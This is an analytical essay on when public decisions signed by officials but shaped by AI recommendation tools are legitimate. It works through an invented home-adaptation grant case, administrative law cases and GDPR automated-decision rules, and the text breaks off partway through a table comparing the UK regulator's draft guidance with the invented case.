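# Public decisions that officials sign and AI recommendations shape: when they are legitimate

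## Who decides when an official acts on AI advice

Many public bodies use software to advise the officials who make their decisions. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes homelessness services in North America that rank clients by predicted risk, and public schools that score pupils to choose who gets help to avoid dropping out. Such programs are recommendation tools, a term that covers any software, from a statistical score to a language model, whose output advises an official who formally decides. The official keeps formal authority, which is the legal right to make the decision. Real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, can belong to others, such as the people who designed the tool or chose its settings.

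### One file, from application to signature

In this invented case, a city runs a fund for home adaptations such as ramps and stairlifts. One spring, 1,000 households apply, and the money covers 80 grants. One officer has the legal power to grant or refuse applications, and she has two working days of seven and a half hours each to decide. If she read every file, she would have 54 seconds for each, so the city has bought a recommendation tool.

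Mr Hale, who is 71 and uses a wheelchair, applies for a ramp. His file holds a form, a builder's quote and a four-page letter from his doctor. The tool scores every application for need from 0 to 100. The city's screening threshold, the score that determines whether a case goes forward, closes or gets a default outcome, is 70. Of the 1,000 applications, 100 clear it, and the other 900 households receive a standard refusal with the officer's name printed at the bottom. Mr Hale scores 72 and ranks 84th.

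The officer now has nine minutes per file. The first 80 arrive with a box already ticked "approve" and the last 20 with a box already ticked "refuse". Mr Hale's also comes with a five-line summary and a draft letter refusing him on the grounds that other households had greater need. The doctor's letter, one click further on, mentions that there are four steps at his front door and that he has not been outside since January. The summary includes neither fact. The officer reads the summary, thinks he sounds better off than the people above him, and confirms the refusal, which goes out over her signature. To grant the ramp, she would have had to open the attachments, write her own reasons and take the money from someone in the first 80.

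### How the tool set the agenda

Agenda-setting means choosing which cases, options or facts reach the decision-maker, in what order and with what default. The city's tool did this by filtering, ranking, and supplying a default with reasons.

The filter removed 900 files before the officer saw them. She could disagree with anything on her screen, but she could hardly disagree about a household she had never heard of. Somebody at the city or the supplier set the limit of 70 files, perhaps considering only how many one person can get through in two days.

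Ranking matters most when money runs out partway down a list. Suppose the city has 80 grants and the tool sorted the 100 forwarded households into bands, with 60 in "critical" and 40 in "high". If the city funds the bands in order, everyone in "critical" gets a grant, households in "high" have a 50% chance each at the remaining 20, and everyone lower down has no chance. Moon and Guha compare this with a weighted rule, under which each group gets a fixed share. The city could, for instance, reserve 40% of the grants, or 32, for wheelchair users. They show that under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. The two rules pick different people from the same applications, so choosing between them is a choice about who gets a ramp. In the invented city, that choice was made before the officer opened a file.

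The default and the written reasons made agreeing easier, since it took one click, while disagreeing took an afternoon of small tasks. Psychologists also describe automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as the doctor's letter did here. The draft letter also becomes the record from which a reviewer will later judge the decision, so the record can contain a well-argued refusal even if nobody read the file. Tony Bader, a business executive, makes a similar argument about companies in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). He argues that a recruiter with an AI shortlist still approves the hire, but much of the choosing happened earlier. His piece is an opinion and offers no measurements of how often this happens.

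### What would make the refusal legitimate

Mr Hale will not like his letter. Whether he nevertheless has reason to accept it is a question about legitimacy, the rightful standing of a decision. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, sets a demanding test: arguments for legitimacy have to establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against a person's own preferences. He finds two sources for such a duty in Abraham Lincoln's formula about government by the people and for the people. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third, the quality of what happens between the public's demands and the results. She calls it "throughput". In the invented city they would look like this:

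- **Participation** (government by the people): residents helped to settle, through the council or a consultation, that wheelchair users should come first.
- **Procedure** (throughput): the officer applied published criteria to every household in the same way.
- **Results** (government for the people): the ramps went to the people who most needed them.

On Schmidt's account, good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for either failing, but biased or incompetent procedure casts doubt on both results and participation. If the same holds for a city fund, a careful signing routine would not make up for a tool that sends ramps to the wrong houses, and a sham routine could discredit a tool even if it chose the right ones. Schmidt suggests this about how the public perceives the European Union, but does not test it with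 opinion data.

Some writers use "legitimacy" to describe what people believe. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses it to mean that the people under a power recognise it as rightfully exercised. He points to social media companies, which gave people far more reach but still provoked a quarrel over who had put them in charge of public speech. People's beliefs can differ from whether a power is in fact rightful, since a city could persuade its residents to trust a bad tool or lose their trust over a good one. What Mr Hale owes the city depends on whether the power is rightful, although a city that ignores what its residents believe will soon have practical trouble.

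Procedure includes two narrower ideas, accountability and contestability. Accountability means that an identifiable official must explain a decision to a body or public that can question it and impose consequences. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, break accountability into the same parts: information, discussion of that information, and possible rewards or sanctions. For example, a council committee calls in the officer, asks why so few ramps got money, and can take the fund away from her. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, learn the basis of a decision, dispute it and have it changed. For example, Mr Hale obtains the summary, points to the doctor's letter, and gets his ramp.

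Committee oversight and a right of appeal can easily exist without each other. A committee can question the officer for an hour about totals while Mr Hale has nowhere to send his complaint, and he can win an appeal without anyone having to answer for the 900 files.

### Staff set agendas before software did

This problem is older than computers. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) accused political scientists of looking only at the power visible in open decisions. They argued that people also exercise power when they maintain rules of procedure that keep some issues from coming up. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called this "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues. A footnote to the 1962 article adds that the people who dominate in this way may be unaware of it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged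 their position. That fits the city rather well, since nobody there needed to want Mr Hale kept indoors.

Clerks who sort the post and aides who condense reports to one page already influence what officials consider. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, observe that a country's president controls only a few of the decisions that the executive branch makes. The objection that software shapes what officials see is therefore too broad, because it would apply to any government with a staff. A sound objection must identify how software's influence differs from that of staff, and there are four possible differences to examine.

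One difference is scale. A clerk with unusual views about ramps affects only the files they handle, but a threshold affects all 1,000 applicants and those in any other city that bought the same tool and kept the same settings.

Different clerks make different mistakes, so an applicant who fails with one may do better with another next year, whereas a tool will repeat its mistake on every similar file. But uniform treatment is a large part of what people mean by fairness. An auditor can also rerun the tool on last year's files with a threshold of 60 to find out who would have got through, a check that isn't possible with clerks.

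Abiri gives two causes of opacity in AI models. Some models use statistical inference too complex for lay people, and often experts, to follow. In other cases, the supplier keeps the workings secret as a trade secret. A new contract can solve only the second problem. Clerks are opaque too, because people are often wrong about their own reasons, but a committee can question a clerk and hold her to her answer.

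Finally, the tool often comes from an outside supplier, whereas a clerk works under the same chain of command as the officer. Abiri worries about private companies that set rules for the public without public authorisation, mainly platforms and the makers of large AI models. A city's purchase is a milder case, because an official signed the contract and could end it. But the same worry applies if the supplier chose the scoring formula and no one at the city could describe it.

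### What the official knows

A simple economic model by Aghion and Tirole shows how an adviser with no formal power can still control decisions. A superior has the right to decide, and a subordinate makes proposals. There are several possible projects, which all look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is bad enough that picking at random is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e.

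Put the officer in the superior's place and the tool in the subordinate's. If the officer is informed, she takes the option she prefers, whatever the tool proposes. If she is uninformed and the adviser is informed, her best course is to accept the proposal, because any other pick would be a guess. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The adviser's proposal therefore decides the matter in (1−E)e of all cases. With an adviser who is informed nine times in ten:

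| Official informed (E) | Adviser informed (e) | Official's own choice decides | Adviser's proposal decides | Nothing happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The officer's formal authority is the same in every row. What changes is how much she knows.

Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without a judgement of one's own that could have led to refusal. In this model it is the sensible thing for an ignorant official to do, and how much harm it does depends on how often the adviser's favourite is also the one she would have picked. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and write it α. Take α = 0.8 and the first row of the table. In about 65 of the 81 cases that the proposal decides, the official gets what she would have chosen had she known. In the other 16 she gets something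 else and does not find out. (Aghion and Tirole distinguish all this from a superior who does know better and lets a small matter pass, to earn a reputation for restraint.)

The official also chooses how much to investigate. Her gain from investigating is (1−αe)B, where e is the probability that the tool is informed and B is the value to her of the right choice. Suppose α is 0.8 and the city replaces a tool that is informed half the time with one that is informed nine times in ten. Her gain from reading the file herself drops from 0.6B to 0.28B, so a better tool gives even a conscientious, unbiased official less reason to read it. Overload also discourages reading, because extra attention to any one file is harder to spare when she has more of them. With a short deadline she makes only a cursory check, and if she trusts the tool enough she makes none.

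Aghion and Tirole's account fits software imperfectly, but one of the differences is useful. Much of their article is about why a superior might want to interfere less. A human subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, so close supervision reduces his initiative. A scoring program's effort doesn't depend on whether officials follow its advice, so this reason for leaving the adviser alone disappears, or applies only to the engineers who maintain the program.

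Their distinction between hard and soft information does carry over to AI advice. Hard information is something the superior can verify once she has it, while soft information is only a suggestion. Hard information gives even an uninformed superior some leverage, since she can refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate shows that it is not harmful. A score of 72 with no supporting evidence is soft. A score with a link to the page of the doctor's letter that produced it is harder, because the officer can check that page.

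### What the official can choose from

Knowledge is not always enough. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums in which only a school board or bureau may propose a budget, and it puts a single one to the voters. If they reject it, they get a fallback fixed by law.

Suppose one official decides in place of the voters. Her ideal budget for some programme is 50, the status quo, which continues if she refuses, is 20, and she dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. (Romer and Rosenthal assume only that her satisfaction falls on both sides of her ideal. Equal dislike lets us calculate the exact limit.) The status quo is 30 below her ideal and a budget of 80 is 30 above it, so she finds them equally bad and will accept any take-it-or-leave-it proposal from 20 to 80. A proposer who wants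 the largest possible budget will ask for 80 and get it.

She is then as well off as if she had refused. Her right to refuse prevents an outcome of 81 but brings her no closer to 50. If the fallback were 35, the most she would accept is 65, and if it were zero she would accept 100. The worse the fallback is for her, the more the proposer can get. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain sum without a vote, based on its spending in 1916. They predicted that, other things equal, districts where this sum was small should spend more, because their voters face a worse alternative. Their 1978 article leaves testing the prediction to later work.

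This official knows everything relevant, so careful reading would not help her, but a second proposal would. If anyone else could propose 50, she would accept it. The proposer has power only because no one else can offer her options.

An official who can edit a recommendation tool's draft does not formally face a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She comes close to one when editing takes more time than she has and the alternative to approving is an empty form and a missed deadline. The comparison also holds only where someone behind the tool wants large budgets, such as a department that chose what the tool should maximise. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the proposer cannot change it. Whoever configures a tool may have more power than that proposer, because they may be able to set the fallback too, for instance with a rule that a proposed refusal takes effect unless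 the officer objects within five days.

### The 900 files

The usual check on whether an official is really deciding is the override rate, the share of recommendations put before officials that they do not follow. Suppose the officer at the home adaptations fund is thorough this time and reverses 20 of the 100 files the tool forwards. She refuses ten households the tool recommended approving and gives their grants to ten it recommended refusing.

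She overrides 20% of the recommendations she sees, which would probably please an inspector, but she has changed the outcome for only 20 of the fund's 1,000 applicants, or 2%. She never saw 900 of the files, so even if she had reversed every recommendation on her screen, she could have changed no more than 10% of outcomes. A household with a score of 69 had no chance, whatever she did. To find out how many people like Mr Hale are among the 900, the city would need someone to read a sample of those files.

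A low override rate is also ambiguous because it can mean either that the official knows few of her files or that she rarely disagrees with the tool. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the chance that an official overrules an adviser's proposal is E(1−α), where E is the chance that she knows the file and 1−α is the chance that she would then disagree. An official who knows one file in ten and would disagree with the tool a fifth of the time overrides 2% of proposals. So does an official who knows half her files and would disagree 4% of the time, but only the second official has much real authority.

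An override rate near zero can even mean that the official is firmly in control. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. All of them pass, but it would be wrong to conclude that he has power over Congress. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but for the same reason they would correct the count for proposals that a subordinate never made because he knew they would fail. If the city had fitted its tool to the officer's own past grants, she might reverse almost nothing because the list already follows her judgement. Anyone who publishes an override rate should therefore also report how many cases never reached an official and where the recommendations came from.

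People who accept all of this still disagree about what would make the signed decision in Mr Hale's letter legitimate. Some hold that it is enough if an accountable official answers for the decision and the results are good, however briefly she looked at the file. Others require meaningful human involvement, the legal idea that a person must be able to change the outcome and must consider the case, not just sign it. Still others start with the public, which they think must authorise the tool, including its threshold and ranking rule, before any official acts on its advice.

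## The view that an accountable official and good results suffice

The city's lawyer would probably defend the decision to refuse Mr Hale by saying that the officer had the legal power to refuse him, that she used it, and that the council can make her answer for it. An economist might add that the ramps went to needier people than they would have if she had worked through the pile alone. A person can accept either argument without the other. Both treat the nine minutes she had for his file as largely irrelevant.

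### What judges ask about the person who signed

Much of the American legal argument goes back to a dispute over livestock fees. In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that market agencies, firms that sold animals on commission, could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. Congress had required a "full hearing" before any such order. The agencies sued, claiming that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him in private.

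In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture was invalid if an assistant had heard and considered the evidence and the Secretary had not. Staff could sift and analyse the evidence for him, but the Court said that ["the one who decides must hear"], a line later courts still quote. The Court added that if the Secretary could lawfully hand the job to an assistant, the assistant should make the order as well.

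The Secretary then testified. Staff had collected the evidence before he took office, about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 of statistics. He had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift", and had read the agencies' briefs at home. The Bureau of Animal Industry, which had argued the government's side, wrote 180 findings, which he signed after changing a few rates. Asked whether the conclusion was his own, he said it represented his "independent reactions" to the bureau's findings.

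In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to examine how well the Secretary of Agriculture had grasped the record. It still struck down his order, because the agencies had not seen the bureau's findings until the order arrived and so could not dispute them. The Secretary issued a new order, and a lower court let the agencies question him about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said this should never have happened. It reasoned that questioning a judge in that way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility" and that administrators were owed the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court left room for such questions where there is a strong showing of bad faith.

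British judges reached a more relaxed rule in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A company objected to the requisition of its factory because Parliament had given the power to a minister, but a civil servant had used it. A textbook chapter, *The grounds of challenge*, quotes Lord Greene's reply that public business "could not be carried on" if ministers had to exercise every power themselves. In law the official's decision was the minister's, and the minister answered for it to Parliament. Lord Greene added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for that too.

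The *Morgan* cases help the city less than its lawyer might like. When the government asked for a rehearing in 1938, the judges replied that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". So he did have a duty to consider it, though the 1941 ruling made a breach very hard to prove. The 1938 ruling is also the closest to Mr Hale's complaint, since he never saw the five-line summary that led to his rejection. He may not be able to use it, because it concerned a proceeding much like a trial, with the agencies' livelihoods at stake, and a grant application probably isn't one.

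Some judges have also refused to let a minister rely on a summary. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, recalls the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a statute required a minister to "consider" representations about a site sacred to First Nations women. He read a digest of important ones, and the judges held that he had considered only somebody else's view of them. How much thought the law requires therefore depends partly on the statute's wording.

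### Putting software in the staff's place

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, concluded that American administrative law could largely accommodate machine learning. One constitutional worry is that an agency might pass its power to someone with interests of their own. They answered that an algorithm has no such interests and that officials must state its goal in mathematical form, which is more exact than the instructions most clerks get. American courts also consider the risk of error when deciding how much procedure a person is due, so a more accurate tool can count in an agency's favour.

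Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this view treats algorithms as "benign computational tools" when many of them work more like management, steering front-line staff and checking their work. He asks whether a tool that in effect binds the people who use it is a rule that the agency should have published for comment first. The same question might apply to the tool used by the home adaptations officer, who needs an afternoon to depart from a ticked box.

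The most developed recent version of the legal argument comes from Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They start from the idea that a bureaucracy is legitimate when everyone with responsibility in it answers, directly or through superiors, to an elected official. Such accountability works on people because they mind losing their rank, income or liberty. It doesn't work on software, because whoever runs a program can delete its memory of a penalty or instruct it to disregard the penalty. If an office treats the program as responsible anyway, the blame has no effect. They call such an arrangement an "ethics sink".

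Nobody can punish a procedure manual or a filing system either, and ministries use both without losing their legitimacy. Schmitz and Bryson want AI to have the same standing, as part of the structure through which responsible people act. They attach conditions:

- Every decision that AI affects must have a clear and just line of human accountability.
- People must be able to verify that the outputs are correct and appropriate.
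- AI must not weaken either the faithful execution of legislation or "stewardship", the long-term capacity of public institutions to serve the public.

People who hold this view don't think officials need to know how a model works inside. If a program lists the disputed points in two documents, a person can read the documents and check the list.

### Why an official might sensibly rubber-stamp

Samaha (2025), in *Rubber Stamps*, defends rubber-stamping, which most people would expect an accountable official to avoid. In his abstract, which Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room* reprints, he calls the case against it in government "surprisingly limited". Daniel Walters sets out the reasoning in a 2026 review for Jotwell. An official could judge each case herself, or the law could give the adviser both the work and the official title. With a rubber stamp, the adviser does the work and the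 official keeps the title. In theory this is usually inefficient, because a rote review adds little and a careful one repeats the adviser's work. It makes sense when the official has far more decisions than she has time to make and the law or the budget rules out the alternatives, or when the decisions are minor.

Workloads like that are common. According to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, the average judge at the US Social Security Administration decided nearly 540 cases in 2013, more than two each working day, and the average immigration judge resolved matters for more than 1,000 people. The legal scholar McAlister describes a second-tier track in the federal courts of appeals, on which staff attorneys resolve poor people's appeals without oral argument or meaningful oversight by judges. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* cites a 2018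 study of death penalty appeals in Harris County, Texas, which found that judges adopted the prosecutors' findings of fact in 96% of the cases it counted.

These examples support Samaha's point that rubber-stamping is ordinary, but they give little reason to approve of it, since the people affected were poor or condemned to death. The Texas figure also illustrates a problem that the workload defence tends to leave aside. Once a judge has signed a prosecutor's draft, it becomes an official finding that other courts must defer to and later judges are reluctant to reopen.

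Pasquale describes how the same thing could happen with AI. Nevada's employment department planned a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals and draft a ruling, aiming to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review the draft and sign or revise it. But a court hearing a further appeal can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so if a tired referee missed the tool's mistake, it could stand.

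Samaha himself warns that machines that can easily write reasons make rubber-stamping "easier to hide and harder to stop". A page of specific reasons used to be weak evidence that somebody had thought about a case, because writing one took effort. Mr Hale's refusal letter shows that such a page now proves little.

Walters also notes that American constitutional law may be turning against the practice of signing unread work. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court said that the president cannot delegate the duty to supervise, and it is hard to see how a signature on unread work counts as supervision. His opening example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which had no power to cancel federal spending and so needed the signatures of officials who did. A court has ruled on one set of these cancellations, which involved grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities.

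### The argument from results

Human officials are far from perfect. Haim notes that large American systems for deciding individual claims have been so inconsistent that the outcome can depend on which official gets the file. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, points out that no immigration or welfare official can check their reasoning against all past decisions, as software can, and that people act on whim without noticing. He adds that biased programming or data can undermine software's advantage.

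The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions made after arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) used them to train a program to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers partly solved this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, had the program choose which of them it would have jailed, riskiest first, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the outcomes.

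Their simulations suggested that the program could cut what they counted as crime, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. However, the simulations assumed that the program's choices took effect, while studies of judges who receive real scores measure what people do with the advice.

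In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai use findings like these to make a general challenge to critics of algorithmic tools. They argue that human judgement is itself a kind of algorithm, impaired by fatigue, poor memory and prejudice, and that committees are prone to groupthink. Critics should therefore compare a tool with the officials it would assist or replace, and a tool that is opaque and sometimes wrong may still be the better choice. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to make that comparison case by case, and to adopt a tool only where it demonstrably improves on what they have.

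Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered whether people have a right to a human decider anyway. He found no general justification for one in accuracy, in the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, in the need for individual treatment, or in wider side effects. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, roughly one from a system whose operators have kept its errors and biases in check.

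The results argument favours deference only if officials can't tell when to disagree with the tool. Suppose the city's tool gets 85 of the 100 forwarded files right and the officer, reading quickly, gets 75. If she always follows her own view, ten more households get the wrong answer than if she signs every recommendation. But if ten of the tool's fifteen mistakes are files like Mr Hale's, where the score ignored a decisive fact in an attachment, and she could spot and overrule only those ten, the errors would fall to five. Whether officials can tell when to disagree is a question for field trials, including those in child welfare screening.

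The two arguments lead to different conclusions if the tool does better than the officer and she can't improve on it. The economist then has no use for her signature, and the city could save her salary. The lawyer still needs her, because someone has to answer for the refusals. But it is odd to base a duty to accept a decision on the presence of someone the city keeps on only to take the blame.

### Can software stand in for a clerk?

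Pasquale rejects the comparison of AI with a clerk who writes memos for a judge. He says a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, while generative AI is "merely a next-token predictor" and can't appreciate what a refusal would do to someone. The description of the mechanism is a weak objection, since a program that predicts text can still give better advice than a clerk. His point about experience is stronger when the decision depends on mercy or hardship. Even then, it seems to be more a reason for the officer to read Mr Hale's letter herself than to prefer a clerk's summary to a program's.

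The analogy is harder to defend when it comes to questioning. A language model can generate an explanation of why Mr Hale came 84th that is as fluent as any clerk's, but the council committee can't hold the model to that explanation, which may not describe what produced the ranking. Schmitz and Bryson propose checking the output itself, which works well for the summary. Anyone who compares the summary with the doctor's letter can see that it left out the four steps.

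It works much less well for the score, because nobody can look at a single file and see that 72 is right. The city also doesn't learn how the households it refused would have fared with a ramp, a gap that Kleinberg and colleagues had to work around. An auditor can test scores only over hundreds of cases, so whoever runs the programme can verify them, but the officer handling a single file hardly ever can.

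This matters for discipline as well. Schmitz and Bryson use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they could not control. They say that an accountable person needs both something to lose and room to decide. The officer has plenty to lose but had no say over the 900 households below the threshold and little over Mr Hale. By their test, the city's letter should carry the name of the manager who bought the tool and accepted a threshold of 70, not the officer's.

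Lord Greene's remark about ministers who choose someone too junior also applies well to that manager, who would have to answer for choosing an unfit tool. It is less clear whether the rest of *Carltona* applies, since he was talking about responsible officials inside a department. Illingworth (2020) argues in *Medieval institutions* that the doctrine is "dangerously uncertain" after a Supreme Court ruling that year, *R v Adams*, and may become irrelevant as governments adopt AI. Sales (2025), the judge mentioned earlier, explains in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that English public law grew up around the control of individual officials, which makes it awkward to apply to a system spread across suppliers and analysts. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a project on automated public decisions in September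 2025. It considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising them, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

Voters can remove neither the software nor a clerk, but they can remove the politicians above the clerk. Accountability therefore depends on whether those politicians control the people who run the software. In the United States that control has become more direct. Jotwell's *The Unitary Executive at the Border (and Beyond)* reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president.

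Schmitz and Bryson see a drawback as well as benefits in a stricter chain of command. They value a civil service whose members differ in outlook, because some of them will question a bad instruction or blow the whistle. Uniform software could reduce that variety and leave institutions less able to resist an extreme government, even a lawfully elected one. Better verification would not remove this difference between software and human staff, and Schmitz and Bryson's third condition is meant to guard against it.

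### Who chose what the tool predicts

Coglianese and Lehr's defence relies on officials stating the goal. For bail, New York legislators had largely set the goal by requiring judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Even so, Kleinberg and colleagues worried that judges might be pursuing another goal that the data did not record. If so, an algorithm's better predictions of missed court dates would prove less than they seemed to.

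The city has no such statute, and nobody records "need" as an event. Suppose the supplier trained the tool on ambulance calls for falls, because the city had those data. Mr Hale has not been outside since January, so he is unlikely to fall on his front steps. The tool could be perfectly accurate and still give him a low score, missing the reason he wants a ramp. If the supplier had used admissions to residential care instead, he might have ranked near the top. Somebody has to choose which outcome the tool should predict before anyone can say which predictor is better, and a test of accuracy can't settle that choice.

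Defenders of the results argument can fairly reply that officials have always relied on private, unwritten notions of need that vary from one official to the next, whereas a target written into a specification can at least be disputed. But people can dispute a target only if they can find it, and often they can't. Sales gives the example of the Home Office's visa "streaming" tool, an opaque system whose risk ratings significantly affected applicants' chances. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, which had campaigned against the tool, announced that the department would stop using it.

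The council could meet the objection by voting on the target in public and putting a named manager in charge of the audits. Mr Hale would then have something definite to accept or campaign against. But the vote and the audits would then justify his letter, and the officer's signature would add very little to that justification.

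## The view that the official's involvement must be meaningful

If the officer's signature adds so little to Mr Hale's letter, the city could drop the signature or make it meaningful. People who prefer to make it meaningful hold that a signature counts only if the signer could have judged the case and did judge it. The officer never opened the doctor's letter, so she did not judge the case and arguably could not have.

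This claim is narrower than the right to a human decider that Aziz Huq rejected. On this view, a government may let a machine decide if it says so and gives people the protections that go with automated decisions, but it may not then print an officer's name at the bottom. Anyone who received Mr Hale's letter would assume that somebody had weighed his needs against other people's, but nobody had. Samaha's defence of rubber stamps doesn't meet this complaint, because a heavy workload explains why the officer skipped the file but doesn't excuse letting Mr Hale think she had read it.

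There is also a practical argument for requiring meaningful involvement. European law gives people extra rights when a machine decides alone. If any signature could remove those rights, public bodies would have a reason to let officials sign with as little review as possible. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, noted that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones. Besides automation bias, it mentioned people who deliberately follow a computer to reduce their own share of the blame.

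### A token reviewer does not count

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal idea behind this view to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The European Union adopted the idea in a 1995 directive and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

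Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token human step doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Suppose Mr Hale's city is in the EU. No person considered the refusals sent to the 900 households below the threshold, so the officer's printed name makes no difference, and the city needs a law or the households' consent to decide their cases this way. Mr Hale's case is harder to classify. The officer had the authority to grant his ramp, but she looked at a five-line summary, far less than all the relevant data. A regulator who took the guidelines literally would probably call her review a token one.

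Regulators have mostly had easier cases. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them, according to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The French authority, CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* that the Dutch authority treated certain deactivations as automated because no human took part in them, so it did not have to say how much review would have been enough. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal.

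The European Commission may also loosen the rule. In November 2025 it proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which processing is allowed. The text was still unsettled when PPC Land, a trade news site, reported the Uber fine.

### When the score is already the decision

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled out one way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank's customer a poor score, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

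The judges saw that she could be left with no one to explain the score, because the bank hadn't calculated it and the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything. They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the company using it "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by Rijo. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

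This test focuses on the score rather than the signer. Under the *SCHUFA* approach, Mr Hale could show that the city's refusals nearly always follow the tool's list, without having to prove what the officer was thinking during those nine minutes.

But "draws strongly" is hard to define once a person exercises some judgement. The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous for the same reason as a low override rate. The ruling also concerned two separate organisations. If the city built and ran its own tool, the gap that worried the judges would not exist, although it would be strange if scoring in-house let a city avoid Article 22.

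In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula would not satisfy this, though telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

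For Mr Hale, such an explanation might read, "Had the tool counted the four steps at your door, you would have scored 79 and received a grant." He could act on that. But the right to this explanation depends on the decision being automated, so he may lose it if the city persuades a court that the officer's nine minutes amounted to meaningful involvement.

### The British rules since February 2026

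The United Kingdom has gone further towards allowing automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, and organisations may now take significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards. Under Article 22C, they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Ministers kept the old restriction for sensitive data, which includes health data. Mr Hale's file mentions a wheelchair and contains a letter from his doctor, so a British city would need explicit consent, or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest, before it could refuse the 900 automatically.

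A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying that phrase must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Parliament left the rest to others. The regulator's reading is in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office. Its criteria are more detailed than the EU's, and they show where the officer falls short:

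| What the ICO's draft expects of the reviewer | The officer with Mr Hale's file |
| --- | --- |
| Reviews the decision while it can still change | Yes, she saw it before the letter went out |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes, for the 100 forwarded files |
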